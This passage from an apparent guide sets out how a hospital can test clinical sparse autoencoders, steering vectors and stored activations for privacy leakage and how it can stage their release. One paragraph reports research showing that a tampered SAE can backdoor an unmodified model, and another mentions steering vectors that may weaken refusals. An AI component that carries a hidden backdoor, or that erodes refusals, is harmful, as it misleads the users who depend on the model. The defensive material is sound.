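The test should measure how well an attacker could tell patients in the training data from similar patients outside it. The 4,000 patients the researchers set aside can serve as the outside group. Patients who arrived later would be a poor substitute, because an attack could tell the two groups apart by date. A hospital therefore has to plan the test before it trains anything.

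The researchers use 1,000 of the held-out patients and 1,000 training patients to build the attack and choose its threshold. They run it once on the other 3,000 held-out patients and 3,000 different training patients. The attack compares the SAE's reconstruction error on each of a patient's notes with that of an SAE trained on public text, then averages the results for that patient. The researchers also train a detector on the residual, where *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* found membership evidence that the reconstruction had lost. Finally, they repeat everything with the public original model, the version outsiders have.

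Testing with the clinical model gives the attack an advantage that outsiders lack, but they could gain it if the weights leak or the hospital releases them. In *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) favor worst-case tests because nobody can control which attacks people will use after a release. The worst-case attack in their free software, SACRO-ML, learns from the real training records and from records outside the training set.

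SACRO-ML also tests whether a model reveals a missing detail in a record. It tries every possible value and guesses only when one clearly fits best. It then divides the share of training records it completes correctly by the share for other records. If it gets smoking status right for 9% of training patients and 6% of other patients, the ratio is 1.5, and anything above 1 counts as a leak. Using a ratio accounts for what a model could infer from general medical patterns. The software is designed for ordinary classifiers, so the hospital would have to adapt it to an SAE.

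An attack may fail only because it is weak. To check, the researchers can overtrain an SAE on data from 1,000 patients, much as Stibbe and colleagues did with their model, and see whether the attack detects those patients. The hospital's privacy office should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. In SACRO-ML, the secure environment's staff set limits in a file that researchers can't edit.

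### Why 100 patients are too few

An attack that never accuses anyone wrongly in a small test may still have a high false-positive rate. If its true rate is $p$, the chance of no false alarms among $n$ independent non-members is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

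| Non-members tested, with no false alarms | Upper limit on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

If the attack flags none of 3,000 non-members, the hospital can say that the attack's false-positive rate is probably no higher than 0.1%. Testing 100 non-members isn't enough to support that limit, because an attack that wrongly flags 1% of people would still produce no false alarms 37% of the time. If the test produces one false alarm, the hospital would need about 4,700 non-members to support the same limit.

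The calculation requires 3,000 different patients. At 15 notes per patient, 3,000 notes come from only 200 people, and if each person's notes all score alike, the limit rises to 1.5%. The attack also has to be fixed in advance. A team that tries 20 attacks on the same patients and reports only the one without false alarms can't use this limit.

The number of training patients the attack finds also needs a margin of error. Stibbe and colleagues' test for depression found no leak in the model with the best validation loss. But the 95% interval for the difference between training and unseen patients ran from −2.6 to +1.6 percentage points, so the test couldn't rule out a small leak.

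### Rare patients and planted records

Suppose the attack flags 36 of the 3,000 training patients, or 1.2%, and none of the 3,000 held-out patients. The leak would barely affect an average measure such as AUROC. But 27 of the 36 are among the 60 training patients in the test who have sickle cell disease, so the attack has found 45% of that group and 0.3% of the other training patients.

Testing 60 patients is enough to reveal a leak this large but not to show that a group is safe. If the attack had flagged none of them, its true detection rate could still be almost 5%.

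The hospital decides to retrain the SAE without the sickle cell patients' notes. The new SAE will probably be less useful for studying that disease. Other patients may also stand out more, so the researchers have to repeat the test.

Retraining also lets them plant records. They write notes for 600 invented patients with rare combinations of conditions and flip a coin to decide whether each patient's notes go into the SAE's training data. The two groups then differ only by chance. With about 300 non-members, the lowest false-positive rate they can demonstrate is about 1%. These records test only for leakage from the SAE's training, because the model itself was never trained on them.

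Researchers can also use planted records to check labels. They include the invented patients when they collect passages for labeling, then search the finished labels for invented details, such as an unusual job. A single match shows that private details can end up in the labels.

The planted records should resemble the real notes most at risk. If a doctor pasted the same paragraph about a patient into 14 notes, the hospital would learn little about that patient's risk by planting a paragraph only once. The hospital also has to publish the same SAE it tested, even though the planted records influenced it. If it retrained the SAE without those records, many of the features would be different, and the test results wouldn't apply to them.

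### Defaults for each artifact

The hospital can normally publish a file if all the data used to produce it, including the model's training data, is public or synthetic. The table gives defaults for artifacts that depend on patients' records.

| Artifact | Default | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| SAE weights | Controlled access until the SAE passes the test and outsiders have tried to attack it | Caution |
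| Labels and cards | Publish with minimum numbers of people and without patient text | Established disclosure practice |
| Stored activations | Don't publish; allow use only in a secure environment | Measurement |
| Steering vectors | Publish a version made from invented text, or add noise | Measurement |

For labels and cards, the hospital counts patients instead of positions and requires at least 10 for each statistic. It also checks the patients left out of each statistic and the largest contributor's share. Antal and colleagues applied their checks before their software produced any cards. The hospital should likewise check each feature before the labeling model sees it, so that the model never describes a feature that concerns only two patients.

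Researchers can replace quotations from notes with invented passages. They have a public model that wasn't trained on the notes write several passages based on the feature's screened label, then run the passages through the clinical model and keep those that activate the feature. The clinical model shouldn't write the passages, because it might reproduce a real note. If none of the passages activates the feature, the label is probably wrong or too vague.

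Adding noise to an average can protect the patients behind it, but the result stays accurate only if the group is large. If patients' ages run from 20 to 90, replacing one patient can change the average age of 12 patients by almost six years, but that of 1,200 patients by at most about three weeks. The noise needed to hide one patient would therefore make the first average too inaccurate to use and hardly affect the second.

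The researchers first try building the steering vector from 300 invented consultations. If that version works about as well as the original, they publish it and keep the original private. If only the real consultations work, they can use Goel and colleagues' method. For a single layer, noise of about 0.035 gives an epsilon just below 1 with a delta of one in a million. Goel and colleagues tested noise in this range, so the vector might still be useful. The hospital should still check whether either vector weakens refusals before its doctors use it.

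A hospital that wants to publish activations anyway can at least measure how easily someone could link them to other records. Bajar and colleagues used a score that a data holder can compute before release if some patients have more than one record. It considers the similarity $t$ of pairs of records and asks how strongly each value suggests that both came from the same person:

$$D = \int p(t \mid \text{same})\,\max\bigl(P(\text{same} \mid t) - P(\text{different} \mid t),\ 0\bigr)\,dt.$$

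For example, suppose there are equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, and 80% of the same-person pairs have high similarity, compared with 20% of the others. A pair with high similarity has an 80% chance of coming from one person and a 20% chance of coming from two. Pairs with low similarity add nothing to the score, so it is $0.8 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.48$, on a scale from 0 to 1. A high score is a good reason not to publish. A low score is less informative, because it depends on the similarity measure and the assumed share of same-person pairs, and an attacker may have a better measure.

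### Why a published file cannot be recalled

If the hospital deletes a published file, people who have already downloaded it can still use their copies, upload them elsewhere or build them into other tools. With an open download, the hospital usually doesn't know who these people are.

Attacks also improve while copies of a released file stay the same. EZ-MIA detected several times as many training-set members as the best earlier attack, so a file that passes a test today may fail one next year. A hospital can't undo a release but can publish more later, so it has good reason to release in stages when the evidence is limited.

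### Choosing the form of release

Several proposals for AI models describe options between secrecy and open publication. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes three of them. Solaiman places releases on a scale from fully closed to fully open, with hosted access and downloadable weights in between. Shevlane proposes structured access, in which a developer offers a model through an interface, monitors its use and can withdraw access. Seger and colleagues advise against unrestricted release of the most capable models and propose staged or gated release instead.

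*Epistemic Norms* has four levels: public, public with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) has three. It also says that if no outsider can check the evidence, even in confidence, authors may mention a result as background but can't use it to argue that a model is safe. The same rule would suit hospitals. A hospital that let no outsider examine its SAE shouldn't cite the SAE as proof that its chatbot is safe.

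Controlled access can mean letting approved people download the file or having them work with it inside a secure environment. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests limiting downloads to credentialed researchers when a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value. The hospital would then know who had the file, but would have to trust them to delete it. A secure environment gives more control because, as DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER* notes, staff check every file before it leaves. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) cites OpenSAFELY in England and the SAIL Databank as evidence that such environments work at scale, though not yet for large-scale AI training.

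Outside researchers may not all need the same access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access, with more information at each level. A researcher checking whether a label is accurate could submit invented notes and see which features fire, while one designing a membership attack would need the model and the SAE's weights.

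Delaying a release is useful only if something will be done to reduce the risk in the meantime, because an HIV diagnosis will be just as sensitive next year. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) advises researchers who find a failure in a deployed model to work with its developers on a fix before publishing the details. In that case, the delay can end when the failure is fixed.

The hospital's SAE passes its second test. The attack flags two training patients and no one else, a difference that could easily be chance. Because one team's attack is weak evidence, the hospital puts the SAE in a secure environment and invites outside groups to attack it. It will reconsider open release after a year. Meanwhile, it publishes the screened labels with invented examples, along with the steering vector made from invented consultations.

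### Records, checksums and corrections

*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a release certificate that lists the versions of the model, the level of access, the tests and their results. The certificate also has a validity period, which is useful because attacks improve. The hospital could make its certificate valid for one year, then repeat the test with the best attacks available.

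When the hospital withholds something, it can publish a short notice giving the file type, access level and next review date. *Epistemic Norms* proposes that at least three people sign it: the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. If someone challenges the decision, a committee with at least half new members reviews it. The hospital would probably also want its data protection officer on the committee.

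Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that a tampered SAE can change the behavior of an otherwise unmodified model, so users need a checksum and a file from a known source. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The hospital should post the checksum somewhere other than the download page, since an intruder who could replace the file could also replace a checksum posted beside it. A matching checksum shows that a user has the hospital's file, but not that the file is private or safe.

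The correction plan should give a contact address and name someone who can take a file down the same day. That person should also notify every registered user, so the hospital needs to keep a list of them. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can stop sharing the affected file at once, but it should wait to release a replacement until several changes have accumulated, so that nobody can isolate that patient's contribution by subtracting one version from the other.

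### If the weights were already public

If the hospital had put the clinical model's weights online a year earlier, the list of data sets would be the same, but several later decisions would change.

Misuse is no longer a reason to withhold the steering vector, because anyone can make a similar one and apply it at home. But the version made from real consultations becomes more dangerous to patients, because an attacker could run a suspected HIV consultation through the exact model and check whether it contributed to the vector. The hospital should still publish only the version made from invented text, or one with enough noise added.

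The test for the SAE needs a different comparison because attackers already have the model. The hospital should measure how much better attacks work with both the model and the SAE than with the model alone. If an attack on the model alone finds 20% of training patients and adding the SAE raises this to 20.2%, withholding the SAE protects only 0.2% of those patients. The hospital could reasonably publish it, as long as the increase is just as small for rare groups. If the SAE had been trained on notes from patients who weren't in the model's training data, the model alone would reveal little about whose notes were used, and the SAE could reveal much more.

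The rules for labels and cards stay the same because readers can understand both without the weights. But if the SAE is also public, withholding a rare feature's card no longer hides what the feature responds to, so the hospital would also have to remove such features from the published SAE.

It is even more important to keep stored activations private, because an attacker with the exact model could use a method like SIPIT to recover the notes from them. Monitoring outsiders' use of a hosted version would accomplish little, since they could run the model themselves.

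The hospital's most urgent task would be to test the model itself. If the model reproduces notes when given the details on an appointment reminder, that leak matters far more than any decision about the SAE, and the hospital should take the weights down even though it can't recover existing copies.

### Does restriction slow research and favor large institutions?

Critics could object that restrictions slow AI safety research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that the possibility of misuse doesn't justify restricting interpretability research, although it advises researchers to withhold some detailed analyses of safety-critical behavior. Outside checks are already rare. In a pilot review of ten AI alignment papers for *Epistemic Norms*, none had independent verification of its central claim, though the sample was tiny and only one person coded it. Restricting access would probably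 make independent verification even rarer.

The procedure limits this drawback by not restricting most interpretability research. Artifacts from public models and public text can go online as they do now. A hospital can also publish its code, methods and test results while it keeps the SAE in a secure environment, so other researchers can criticize its work and repeat it on their own data. *Epistemic Norms* gives the similar example of drug companies, which publish trial protocols and side effects but not how to synthesize the drug.

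Controlled access still loses some discoveries, because researchers often find interesting features by browsing, and they are less likely to browse if they first have to apply and explain what they are looking for. Secure access is a constraint for a student who waits three months for an account, although RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* expresses the hope that it will become a foundation for innovation instead. Hospitals could reduce the problem by publishing a synthetic version of each project, with a model and SAE trained on invented notes, so that people can develop their methods before they apply.

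The objection that controlled access favors large institutions is harder to answer. A famous university has lawyers to handle agreements and a reputation that reassures committees. Reviewers can also be scarce. The NeurIPS proposal would limit confidential review to five papers per conference cycle in its pilot, and it warns that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the companies they would be reviewing.

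A hospital can judge applicants by their project and training instead of their employer. A shared national environment would spare small hospitals from building their own. The tests needn't be expensive, because SACRO-ML is free and a single consumer graphics card can train small SAEs. But a clinic with only a few hundred patients cannot set aside thousands for testing. It could pool its test with other clinics or publish only artifacts made from synthetic data. Hospitals should also publish how many applications they receive, whom they refuse and how long people wait, so that outsiders can see whether small groups are getting access.
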